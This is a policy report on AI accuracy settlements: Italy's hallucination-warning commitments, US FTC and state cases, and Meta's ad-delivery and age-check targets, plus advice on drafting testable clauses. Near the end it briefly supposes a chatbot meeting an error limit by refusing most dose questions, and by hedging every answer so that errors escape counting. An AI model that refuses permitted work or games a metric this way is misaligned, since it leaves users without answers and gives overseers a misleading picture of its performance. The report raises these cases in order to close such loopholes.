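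Mistral promised to add a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box on its website that Le Chat can make mistakes and users should check its answers. A shorter version appears in the app, where there is less room. The company also promised to translate its terms of use, expand the section on inaccurate outputs and link to the terms from several more places. It had done all of this before the decision. It had four months to complete the one remaining task, translating the whole website.

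Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* describes the company's commitments as precise and "easily verifiable", and they are. Mistral gave the exact words of each warning, supplied screenshots, and set deadlines of one day for the new website warning and one week for the one in the app. DeepSeek's warning follows the language of the question, but Mistral's follows the language of the user's browser or app. Mistral said that this avoids processing more data than necessary and stops the interface from changing repeatedly for people who write in several languages. An inspector whose browser is set to English will therefore see an English warning on Le Chat whatever language they write in, and this is not a breach.

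NOVA AI, the third service, is an app from the Turkish company ScaleUp that gives users access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The authority objected that the app lacked warnings about hallucinations and did not make clear which models users would get, free or paid. In its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, ScaleUp replied that people who choose such a service know more about AI than the average chatbot user. It promised to introduce much the same warnings and translated terms as DeepSeek within 60 days and keep them indefinitely, but reserved the right to ask for changes if the facts or the law changed. Because ScaleUp does not build the models, it could not easily promise that they would make fewer mistakes.

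ScaleUp also agreed to explain what its subscription plans include. It said "unlimited" use has no preset cap, while "extended" use is more than the basic plan allows but still limited. It said it could not put a fixed number on "extended" because capacity depends on how busy the system is and on the length and type of each request. Instead, it promised to estimate the average number of tokens available, which indicates how much text subscribers get. This is the only performance figure in the three Italian settlements, none of which includes a measure of whether the text is true.

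ScaleUp cited the DeepSeek decision as a precedent and argued that accepting similar measures again would be consistent. The authority accepted them, and on 30 April 2026 it announced all three settlements together in AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). According to the announcement, the companies had added permanent warnings under their chat windows. The announcement mentions only one commitment about DeepSeek's models, an agreement to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, and gives no figure for how often hallucinations occur.

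### Accuracy claims in the United States

American authorities have more often started from a number that the company advertised. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent, which is the same number. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied this.

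A hospital could hardly have checked such a claim from its own experience. If its doctors used 1,000 summaries a day, the advertised rate would mean fewer than four severe hallucinations a year, and someone would have to notice each one. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that, to measure the rate, the system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those. On this description, the physician reviews only flagged summaries, so the measured rate would be too low if the second AI missed any severe hallucinations.

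The 2024 settlement sets no limit on the rate but regulates how Pieces describes it. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also give customers documentation of known risks and limitations, and whatever they reasonably need to monitor the product for patterns of inaccuracy. This last duty may be the most useful, because hospitals have the patient records needed to check the product's summaries.

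Texas did not fine Pieces. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the agreement runs for five years, with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces can ask the state to end it after one year, and changes in AI technology or in industry standards for measuring it can support the request. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". It may keep advertising that rate if the claim isn't misleading and it either explains the number or has an auditor's support for it.

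The FTC brought a case against Workado over its tool for detecting AI-generated text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of such text, according to the Federal Register (2025). *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) reports that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, which the FTC compared to a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A detector like this might do well on student essays and fail on product reviews, so an accuracy figure means little unless the seller also says what kind of text it covers.

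Under the final order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. According to the FTC, it must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. The order doesn't require Workado to improve the detector, so the company could comply by deleting the 98 percent claim and selling the same product.

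The FTC reached a similar settlement with IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed that its software was among the most accurate on the market and had "zero gender or racial bias". It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, which the FTC alleged was untrue. The company may now make claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to being fooled by photographs only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The order lasts 20 years and requires IntelliVision to keep records of its tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

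The first step in enforcing these two orders is fairly easy for the FTC. Advertisements are public, and if the company has no test on file, it has broken the order. If it does have one, the dispute is over whether the test was good enough. The phrase "competent and reliable" doesn't specify how many faces a test needs, how they should be spread across skin tones, or whether results from an older version still support a claim about the current one.

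### Rite Aid and Earnest

Two other companies, both users of AI, made promises that cover more of how the system operates. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, some of which linked customers to people whose suspected offenses had taken place thousands of miles away. According to the FTC, employees followed shoppers, searched them or called the police because of these matches, and false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The FTC also said that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it and did not track how often it was wrong afterwards. Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal that the company disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number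 of stores, which it had stopped more than three years earlier.

Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. This ban is clearer than a limit on errors, and checking it doesn't require measuring how often the system makes false matches. But an inspector couldn't easily check it from the sales floor. According to the FTC, when Rite Aid used the technology before, it didn't tell customers and discouraged employees from mentioning it. An inspector would learn more by examining supplier contracts and the store computers.

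Rite Aid had to adopt safeguards for other automated systems that use biometric information to track people or flag them as security risks. It had to tell people when it added them to such a system's database, answer complaints in writing, and stop using any system whose risks to consumers it could not control. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The independent assessments that the FTC announced cover Rite Aid's data security, so they would not measure how many innocent shoppers a system flags.

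The FTC's order covers any machine-based system that analyzes people's biometric information to produce an output for security or surveillance, even with human help. Because this definition is based on what a system does, Rite Aid could not avoid the order just by buying new software from another supplier. It could have done so if the order had named a particular product or version.

Earnest, a student loan company, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office for $2.5 million in July 2025. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that, until 2017, one of Earnest's scoring models considered how often former students of an applicant's college had defaulted on their loans, which was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. It also alleges that Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card until 2023, and that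 it never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. Earnest denied all the allegations.

Earnest promised to test its lending models every year and to identify events that would require additional tests. Model updates are the agreement's first example of such events, and none of the other seven settlements ties new testing to updates. However, the wording is that the events "may include" updates, so Earnest has some choice. The company must also set up a team to oversee its algorithms and give employees a way to report suspected bias without repercussions. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* adds that Earnest must drop certain variables and report on its compliance to the attorney general.

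Earnest's record-keeping requirements go further than those in any of the chatbot cases. At least once a year, Earnest must list every lending model it uses or has developed, with the algorithm and data behind it, its active settings, the dates it was in use and its test results. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision and the price offered. An official with these records could work out which model handled an application and check what it did. The listed records don't include the applicant's race, which US law generally bars lenders from asking about for such loans, so whoever runs the tests would have to estimate it.

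The testing clause does not limit how far approval rates or prices may differ between groups. It requires Earnest to test its models and modify them as needed to comply with anti-discrimination law, which Earnest already had to obey. If a test finds that the model approves 60 percent of White applicants and 52 percent of Black applicants, the agreement gives Massachusetts evidence to dispute the gap's legality but does not establish whether the gap is legal.

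### Which kind of promise dominates

Disclosure is the main commitment in six of the eight settlements. This counts advertising rules as disclosure, since they govern what a company tells its customers.

| Settlement | Main kind of promise | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosure, plus a process commitment | Warning under the chat box | Whether hallucinations have fallen |
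| Mistral | Disclosure | Wording and position of warnings | Whether warnings appear under every language setting |
| NOVA AI | Disclosure | Warnings and descriptions of plans | Estimated average capacity |
| Pieces | Disclosure | Explanation beside each advertised metric | Whether the metric is accurate |
| Workado | Disclosure | Whether evidence for a claim exists | Whether the evidence is good enough |
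| IntelliVision | Disclosure | Whether tests behind a claim exist | Whether the tests support claims about bias |
| Rite Aid | Ban on use, plus process commitments | Notices to customers | Hidden use, and whether safeguards work |
| Earnest | Process | Annual tests and list of models | Whether lending decisions are fair |

DeepSeek's promise about hallucinations concerns an outcome, but it includes no figure, so an official can check it only as a process commitment, by asking what work the company did. None of the obligations described here sets a limit on how often a system may be wrong.

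What companies promise depends partly on what they are accused of, as well as on how hard AI behavior is to measure. In the six disclosure cases, the authorities accused companies of telling people too little or claiming too much, which a company can answer by adding a warning or withdrawing a claim. Rite Aid and Earnest were accused over what their systems had done to people, and the authorities obtained a ban, safeguards and regular testing. The suits that US states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 are still pending. A regulator that wants a limit on false doses will probably have to build its case on the false doses themselves, because a company accused only of failing to warn about them can settle by adding a warning.

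## What happened when settlements put numbers on an algorithm's behavior?

Two settlements with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set numerical limits on the behavior of automated systems. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department limits how much the audience that sees a housing ad may differ by race and gender from the audience eligible to see it. A consent judgment that state attorneys general obtained in August 2026 limits how often Meta's age checks may mistake a teenager for an adult. Neither system is a chatbot, but court oversight of the housing settlement has ended, and researchers outside Meta have tested whether its numerical limits were meaningful.

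### Who gets to see a housing ad

Advertisers on Facebook set which users are eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software selects among them. It selects users it predicts are more likely to respond, so an apartment ad aimed at a whole city can be shown mostly to one racial group. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the algorithms selecting who received housing ads relied partly on legally protected traits. It announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied any wrongdoing, according to the agreement that the Justice Department (2022) filed with its complaint.

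The Justice Department's page on the case lists the terms. Meta paid $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and it agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. It also had to build a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw the ads.

Meta had already settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019 and taken measures against discrimination in its advertising tools. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, recount that a later outside audit of two of those tools, including Special Ad Audience, still found demographic bias. Given that finding, setting a target for the result was a reasonable next step.

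The 2022 settlement did not set the targets. Meta first designed its Variance Reduction System (VRS), and the two sides then agreed on the targets in January 2023, more than six months after the court approved the settlement. According to the Justice Department, that agreement ensured that Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

### Comparing two audiences

Meta (2023) describes the aim as bringing the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience the advertiser targeted. To measure the gap, Meta starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's services in the past thirty days. If women received 52 percent of all the impressions (individual showings of an ad) that went to this audience over the thirty days, the "eligible ratio" for women is 52 percent. Heavy Facebook users therefore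 count for more than people who rarely open it.

Meta then works out the "delivery ratio", the share of this particular ad's impressions that went to each group. With E_g as the eligible ratio for group g and D_g as the delivery ratio, the variance of an ad is

Variance = ½ Σ_g |E_g − D_g|

Suppose women have an eligible ratio of 52 percent, but 1,220 of an apartment ad's 2,000 impressions go to them, which is 61 percent. The gap is nine percentage points for women and nine for men, and half the sum is 9 percent. That is also the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men for the two audiences to match. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else. The outside reviewer calls this calculation Earth Mover's Distance.)

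Meta takes gender from users' own profiles and leaves out people whose gender it doesn't know. It estimates race from surname and zip code, using four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other. These estimates can easily be wrong, so the balance of estimated race, which the settlement controls, may differ from the balance of actual race.

Once an ad is running, VRS measures its variance from time to time and raises or lowers its bid in Meta's ad auctions. Meta holds an automatic auction whenever it has a chance to show someone an ad. Each ad's score is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a quality rating. To choose the bid adjustment, a machine learning model takes the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, and predicts which change will reduce the variance. VRS does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Meta's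 paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), calls this post-processing because VRS corrects the ad system's output without changing the rest of the system. Meta tested VRS in simulations and live comparisons before relying on it for housing ads.

The settlement sets a minimum share of housing ads that must fall within each variance threshold over a four-month reporting period, so individual ads can still have a high variance.

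| Variance of the ad | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Almost one ad in five can therefore miss the 10 percent threshold for race without Meta breaching the settlement. Some allowance is unavoidable, because chance alone produces gaps in small audiences. If Meta showed an ad 300 times to people drawn at random from an evenly divided audience, the gender variance would still exceed 5 percent about 7 percent of the time. With 1,000 impressions, that would almost never happen. But chance doesn't come close to explaining the whole allowance. The parties evidently based the targets on what they thought the system could achieve.

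### What the reviewer could see

The settlement called for an outside reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department consented. Meta pays for the work. Guidehouse issued its first report in June 2023 and had issued five by January 2025. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the reviewer had verified compliance.

For the four months from September 2023, Guidehouse found that 81.3 percent of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10 percent threshold for estimated race, against a target of 80.1 percent. It found that 58.8 percent were within the 5 percent threshold, against a target of 56.8 percent. Meta had reported the same figures.

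The match between Guidehouse's and Meta's figures offers limited reassurance because Meta supplies the data. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a table with a coded identifier for each ad, the impressions each group received, and Meta's own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse then applies the same formula to the same data. This would expose an arithmetic mistake or an invented summary, but not a table in which Meta had miscounted the impressions or assigned them to the wrong groups. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads of its own.

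Privacy protections also make the measurements less exact. Meta adds random noise to some of them and estimates the eligible audience from a sample with a target size of 6,000 users. Guidehouse had no disaggregated data, so it created a synthetic dataset imitating ten days of ad delivery. It had also used synthetic data when the parties were setting the targets, to see how sensitive the results might be to the noise and to the method of estimating race, according to its 2023 report. These were sensible steps given its limited access. Synthetic data can help show how the formula behaves, but it can't show whether a particular apartment ad reached the people Meta said it reached.

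### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, found a way to test VRS using only an advertiser's account. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as a housing ad, so the researchers could turn it on by adding the label. They ran the same ad once with the label and once without, and compared the audiences.

The study couldn't use real housing ads, because advertisers must label those and risk rejection if they don't. It instead used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Delivery of the hair product ad was likely to skew toward Black women and delivery of the golf ad toward White men, and earlier research had found bias in the delivery of the university ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

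The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. Each had 30,000 people, split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers arranged the lists so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They showed the two versions of each ad to separate audiences so that the versions wouldn't bid against each other. They tested six ads for both race and gender, three times each, which made 36 pairs.

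The system reduced variance as the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 tests without the label, and adding the label brought it below 10 percent in every test and below 5 percent in 15 of them. There was less variance by gender to reduce, since 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads were already below 5 percent.

The weakest step in this result is the estimate of Meta's eligible ratios. Outsiders can't see these ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran under VRS, and those ads will naturally be close to their own average. The test is good evidence that the label changes who sees an ad and brings very different ads to a similar audience, but weaker evidence that this is the audience the settlement intended. If Meta were steering all the ads toward the wrong balance, the method would not detect it. The researchers say they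 see no way to get a more precise estimate from outside.

They also measured cost, which Guidehouse receives no data on. On average, an ad under VRS reached 9.82 percent fewer people for the same money, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 percent more. VRS was supposed to shift impressions of the hair product ad away from the groups that were getting too many, but in four of six runs both groups saw less of it. Researchers call this leveling down. For a housing ad, it would mean that the audience became more balanced partly because fewer people in each group heard about the apartment.

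The settlement didn't make this outcome inevitable. When the researchers split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender, the ads generally reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Landlords can't do this themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options based on protected traits and few landlords know the race of their audience. But Meta already estimates race for VRS and could split the budget for them. The researchers offer this as proof that a cheaper method exists, not as a finished design.

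### Room inside the numbers

The targets are exact, but Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet them without helping many people. One reason is that the formula counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the ad would count as perfectly balanced.

Each ad also counts equally toward Meta's target, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The race target lets 19 percent of ads miss the 10 percent threshold. The largest 19 percent of the political ads would account for 78.9 percent of impressions, compared with about 19 percent for a random selection. At the 5 percent threshold,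 which 39 percent of ads may miss, the largest ads would account for 90.3 percent of impressions.

This calculation shows what the terms permit, and the researchers don't allege that Meta exempted its biggest customers. Guidehouse could have checked whether it did, since its table already gives the impressions for each ad. But Guidehouse's job was to verify compliance with the agreed metrics, and an ad system that exempted every large campaign could still meet them.

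### The end of the term

Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said what has happened to the system since. Meta may well have kept it running. It had already volunteered to extend the changes to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

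The results for job and credit ads, which Meta covered voluntarily, suggest what may happen without an agreed number. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Labeled as a housing ad, it reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black. Labeled as a job or credit ad, it reached an audience that was 55 to 60 percent Black, close to the 60 to 65 percent it reached with no label. The variance for the job and credit versions stayed above 10 percent. The evidence is thin because this was a single ad with three repetitions per label. Still, Meta had described the same system for all three categories, and it brought the variance under 10 percent only for housing, where a court could hold it to a target.

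Anyone with an advertising account could repeat the experiment now. If the housing label no longer changed who saw an ad, that would suggest Meta had switched the system off or loosened it. Doing so wouldn't breach the settlement, because the targets would no longer bind Meta.

### The 2026 judgment on teenagers

The second case began in October 2023, when a group of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Meta disputed all the claims. The trial opened on 18 August 2026 and lasted about a week. On 26 August the two sides asked the federal court to enter an agreement they had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on every side, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge signed it that day,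 and PPC Land (2026) reports that all its deadlines run from 27 August.

Twenty-nine states brought the motion, but the wider settlement includes 51 attorneys general and requires Meta to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to the platforms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. If other social media companies accept similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, turn off notifications during school hours and answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

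Most of this is easy to check. An inspector can open a test account with a teenager's birth date and wait two hours. Checking the six-hour promise requires Meta's records, whose time stamps show how quickly Meta answered reports but not whether it answered them correctly. But these protections work only for users whom Meta recognizes as teenagers, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 25 gets none of them. AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026) reports that Meta has one year to identify which of its users are 13 to 17, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make age checks reliable.

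Meta's own method uses AI to look for signs of age in people's pictures and combines these with what they write and how they interact with others, according to Fortune (2026). The company can also buy age checks from specialists such as Yoti and Persona, and some of these checks estimate age from a face scan. Pictures can mislead because the person shown may not be the person who runs the account. Before the settlement, Meta had published no error rates for its system, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. A 2024 evaluation of age-estimation software by the US standards institute NIST found that none of the products it tested was clearly the best.

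The settlement addresses this uncertainty by setting ceilings on the false positive rate, which is the share of tested minors whom the system labels as 18 or over.

| Age of user | Meta's own methods, year one | Meta's own methods, year two | Purchased methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 16 to 17 | 14% | 10% | 10% |

The ceilings are looser for older teenagers, who are harder to tell from adults and who probably lose less when the system gets it wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that calls the settlement a bad deal, has wondered what might pass as a method of Meta's own. EFF (2026) suggests that Meta could treat the owner of an 18-year-old account as an adult, or the spouse of someone whose age it has already checked. It adds that Meta can rely on such a method only if it meets the accuracy standard, which seems to require a formal assessment.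 (EFF gives the year-two ceiling for ages 13 to 15 as 3 percent for both kinds of method, but 5 percent applies to Meta's own.)

The settlement requires accredited testing every year. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and one of the company's best-known critics, told Fortune (2026) that this part of the deal was "reasonably good" because it contained measurement, independent testing and goals. "Meta should be measured on effectiveness, not effort," he said. In this report's terms, he was asking for an outcome commitment instead of a process commitment.

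### What a 5 percent ceiling permits

Suppose a tester collects 2,000 accounts whose owners are known to be 13 to 15, and Meta's system labels 100 of them as adults. That 5 percent error rate is the highest Meta's promise allows, so Meta has kept it. If Meta had four million users of that age, the same rate would leave 200,000 of them without a time limit or overnight block.

The average can hide large differences between age groups. The 100 mistakes might consist of six among 600 thirteen-year-olds, 24 among 700 fourteen-year-olds and 70 among 700 fifteen-year-olds. The system would then pass despite missing one percent of the youngest group and ten percent of the oldest.

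How strict a 5 percent ceiling is also depends on which teenagers are in the sample. If 1,500 of the 2,000 had given Meta their real ages and all 100 mistakes were among the 500 who had lied, the error rate across the whole sample would still be 5 percent, but the system would be missing 20 percent of the people it exists to catch.

A ceiling on each method's error doesn't cap the combined error of several methods. Suppose Meta's own system lets 5 percent of younger teenagers through as adults, and all the others then try a face scan that is wrong 3 percent of the time. If the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, the scan would let through another 2.85 percent of the original group. Almost 8 percent of the teenagers would end up with adult accounts, although each method had met its ceiling.

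If the only limit were on false positives, Meta could also meet it by labeling everyone a minor. Meta is unlikely to do this, since it would lock adults out at midnight and make them prove their age to get back in. It has a commercial interest in not labeling adults as minors, which is perhaps why the states concentrated on minors labeled as adults.

Children under 13 aren't allowed on the platforms, so the ceilings for teenagers don't cover them. The settlement provides for a separate model to find them, with its own negotiated targets. When Meta removes a child under 13, it will also check the ages of the child's friends, according to Fortune. This makes sense because children of that age tend to know each other, but an auditor can learn little from it about how many children the model misses, since nobody has a list of those who lied about their age and weren't caught.

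An independent auditor will oversee the whole settlement. The California Attorney General promises that the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly and be free to raise concerns with the attorneys general. Guidehouse worked from a table of Meta's figures. If the new auditor can examine the accounts and tests behind the age-check figures, it can check the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

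### What a chatbot settlement could borrow

The results from both Meta systems are easy to count because the software either shows someone an ad or doesn't, and treats an account as either an adult's or a minor's. With a chatbot, someone must first read each paragraph it writes and decide whether it contains a false dose.

The parties also agreed on a baseline for judging the results. No fact establishes who ought to see an apartment ad in the way that a birth date establishes a teenager's age, even if Meta doesn't know it. Meta and the Justice Department therefore adopted a convention, the eligible audience, and agreed on a way to estimate race. The convention is open to criticism, as the woman with 100 impressions shows, but it let both sides calculate the same number. A settlement about medicines could similarly name a reference work and treat any stated dose outside its range as false.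 This would cover most ordinary questions, though pharmacists could still disagree about doses for patients with failing kidneys. It would be much harder to find a reference work for judging whether a chatbot is manipulative.

The age checks are a closer model for a chatbot than the housing settlement is. Meta records every ad impression, so the housing settlement could cover all housing ads above a certain size. A chatbot company may store every conversation, but it doesn't know which answers are wrong. It would have to test the system on a sample of cases with known answers, as the age checks do.

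The accusations also mattered. Better warnings were enough to settle DeepSeek's case, but they would not have resolved a complaint that Meta's software kept housing ads from people because of their race. The states had already taken Meta to trial. Both groups of officials also had time and expert help, which a consumer authority with a small staff may not have.

Some of the drafting would transfer directly. Separate ceilings for younger and older teenagers could become separate ceilings for children's and adults' doses, and a limit could tighten in the second year. The weakness in the housing targets would transfer too. A developer that promised an error rate below 2 percent for nine out of ten medicines could keep that promise and still exceed the rate on the most popular painkillers. Weighting each medicine by how often people ask about it would prevent this.

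The researchers' on-and-off comparison could also be used to test DeepSeek's statement to the Italian authority that web search would reduce hallucinations. Users can turn search on or off, so an outsider could ask the same 500 questions both ways and compare how often the model hallucinates. Most safeguards don't have a public switch, but a regulator could ask for one as part of the settlement, even if only its own testers could use it.

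The chatbot equivalent of leveling down is declining to answer. A chatbot that refused nine dose questions out of ten and got the rest right would meet a 2 percent limit on false doses, but people would look for the answer in less reliable sources. Imana and colleagues suggested requiring that VRS not reduce the number of impressions. Similarly, the settlement could set a minimum share of ordinary dose questions that the chatbot must answer.

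## How can a promise be written so that a breach can be proved?

In June 2018 a US appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because no judge could have told whether the company was obeying it. The order required a "reasonably designed" data security program and didn't say what would make a program unreasonable. A promise that a chatbot will be "safe" or "accurate" has the same defect.

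### The LabMD order

Around 2005, someone installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. LimeWire gave strangers access to the manager's documents folder, which came to hold a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A data security firm downloaded the file in 2008, failed to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC alleged that LabMD's security as a whole was inadequate, although it could have built its case on LimeWire alone. In 2016, after LabMD had fought the case, the FTC ordered the company to replace its whole data security program.

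In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Tjoflat, writing for the court, imagines the FTC trying to enforce its order that LabMD maintain a reasonable data security program. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert testifies that it does. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as contempt requires. A judge who ordered x anyway would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had broken it. The FTC could then return to ask for other measures, until the court was in effect managing LabMD's business.

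Tjoflat also writes that if the FTC had limited its case to LimeWire, it might have obtained a "narrowly drawn and easily enforceable" order requiring the company to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs.

Most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar language, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), so the ruling put their enforceability in doubt too. The FTC responded by making its orders more specific, beginning with seven in 2019 (FTC, 2020). The ruling is binding precedent only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and LabMD had never agreed to its order. But a company that signs a vague promise can make much the same argument when the agency tries to penalize it.

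Suppose a developer promises "reasonably accurate" answers about medicines, and a test finds false doses in 3 percent of them. The regulator's expert considers that far too many, while the developer's expert replies that people would find worse on the web. Both may be right, and "reasonably" is too vague to decide between them. "Safe" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify the danger. Drafters can check any promise by asking whether two competent testers, given the same evidence, would have to reach the same verdict.

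### What a testable clause contains

For a breach to be provable, a clause has to define the behavior, the system it covers, the test questions, the grading method, the baseline, the limit, the test dates, the records to be kept and the consequence of a breach.

Hallucination is hard to define in a settlement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but they note another common definition, under which it is text without a basis in the training data or the user's prompt. A chatbot that repeats a false dose from a bad website in its training data has hallucinated only under the first definition. It is also unclear how to count errors in long answers, since an answer with ten false statements could count as one error, the same as an answer with one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid these disputes in *Evaluating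 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by analyzing an abstract set of errors, but the parties to a settlement have to resolve them.

Graded examples help most with borderline cases. One such case is a wrong answer with a hedge, such as "I think the maximum is 6 grams, but check." *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so the parties could dispute whether the remaining quarter were breaches. But if hedged errors are exempt, the developer can avoid a breach by adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer. Another borderline case is an answer to an incomplete question, such as when a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight. In the same study, only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption, and 52 percent of the answers were wrong.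 The clause should specify whether an unstated assumption makes an answer false.

The clause also has to identify the system it covers. In July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash, one of its main models, with the same size, price and basic design as the April version. If a promise named only "V4 Flash", the two sides would argue over which version they meant. Naming the April version would have protected users for only three months.

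A developer that can choose the test questions can largely determine its own error rate. Some models score close to 100 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). AA-Omniscience is a harder test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The best accuracy on it by September 2026 was 67 percent, according to the *AA-Omniscience* page of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs the benchmark. Neither test resembles what people ask a chatbot about their prescriptions, so a clause about medicines would need its own set of questions.

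Researchers often use a second AI model to mark the answers, but it makes mistakes. *TIAR* (2026) reports that the automated judge for AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, agreed with human graders 82.3 percent of the time. That may be good enough to rank models, but it is too inaccurate to enforce a 2 percent limit. Even a judge that wrongly marked only 3 percent of correct answers as false would put a chatbot that made no errors over the limit. The clause should name the graders, the reference works they use and the person who settles disagreements.

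A promise to improve also needs a baseline. The old version has to stay available so that both versions can be tested on the same questions, since next year's may be harder than this year's. The promise must also specify the denominator of any error rate it limits. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by everything the model did not get right, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 480 wrong and declines 120, its hallucination rate is 480 out of 600, or 80 percent. If its successor gets 600 right and 360 wrong, and declines 40, it makes a quarter fewer errors, but its rate rises to 90 percent. This measure is useful for showing what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A regulator worried about harm to users would do better to measure wrong answers as a share of all questions.

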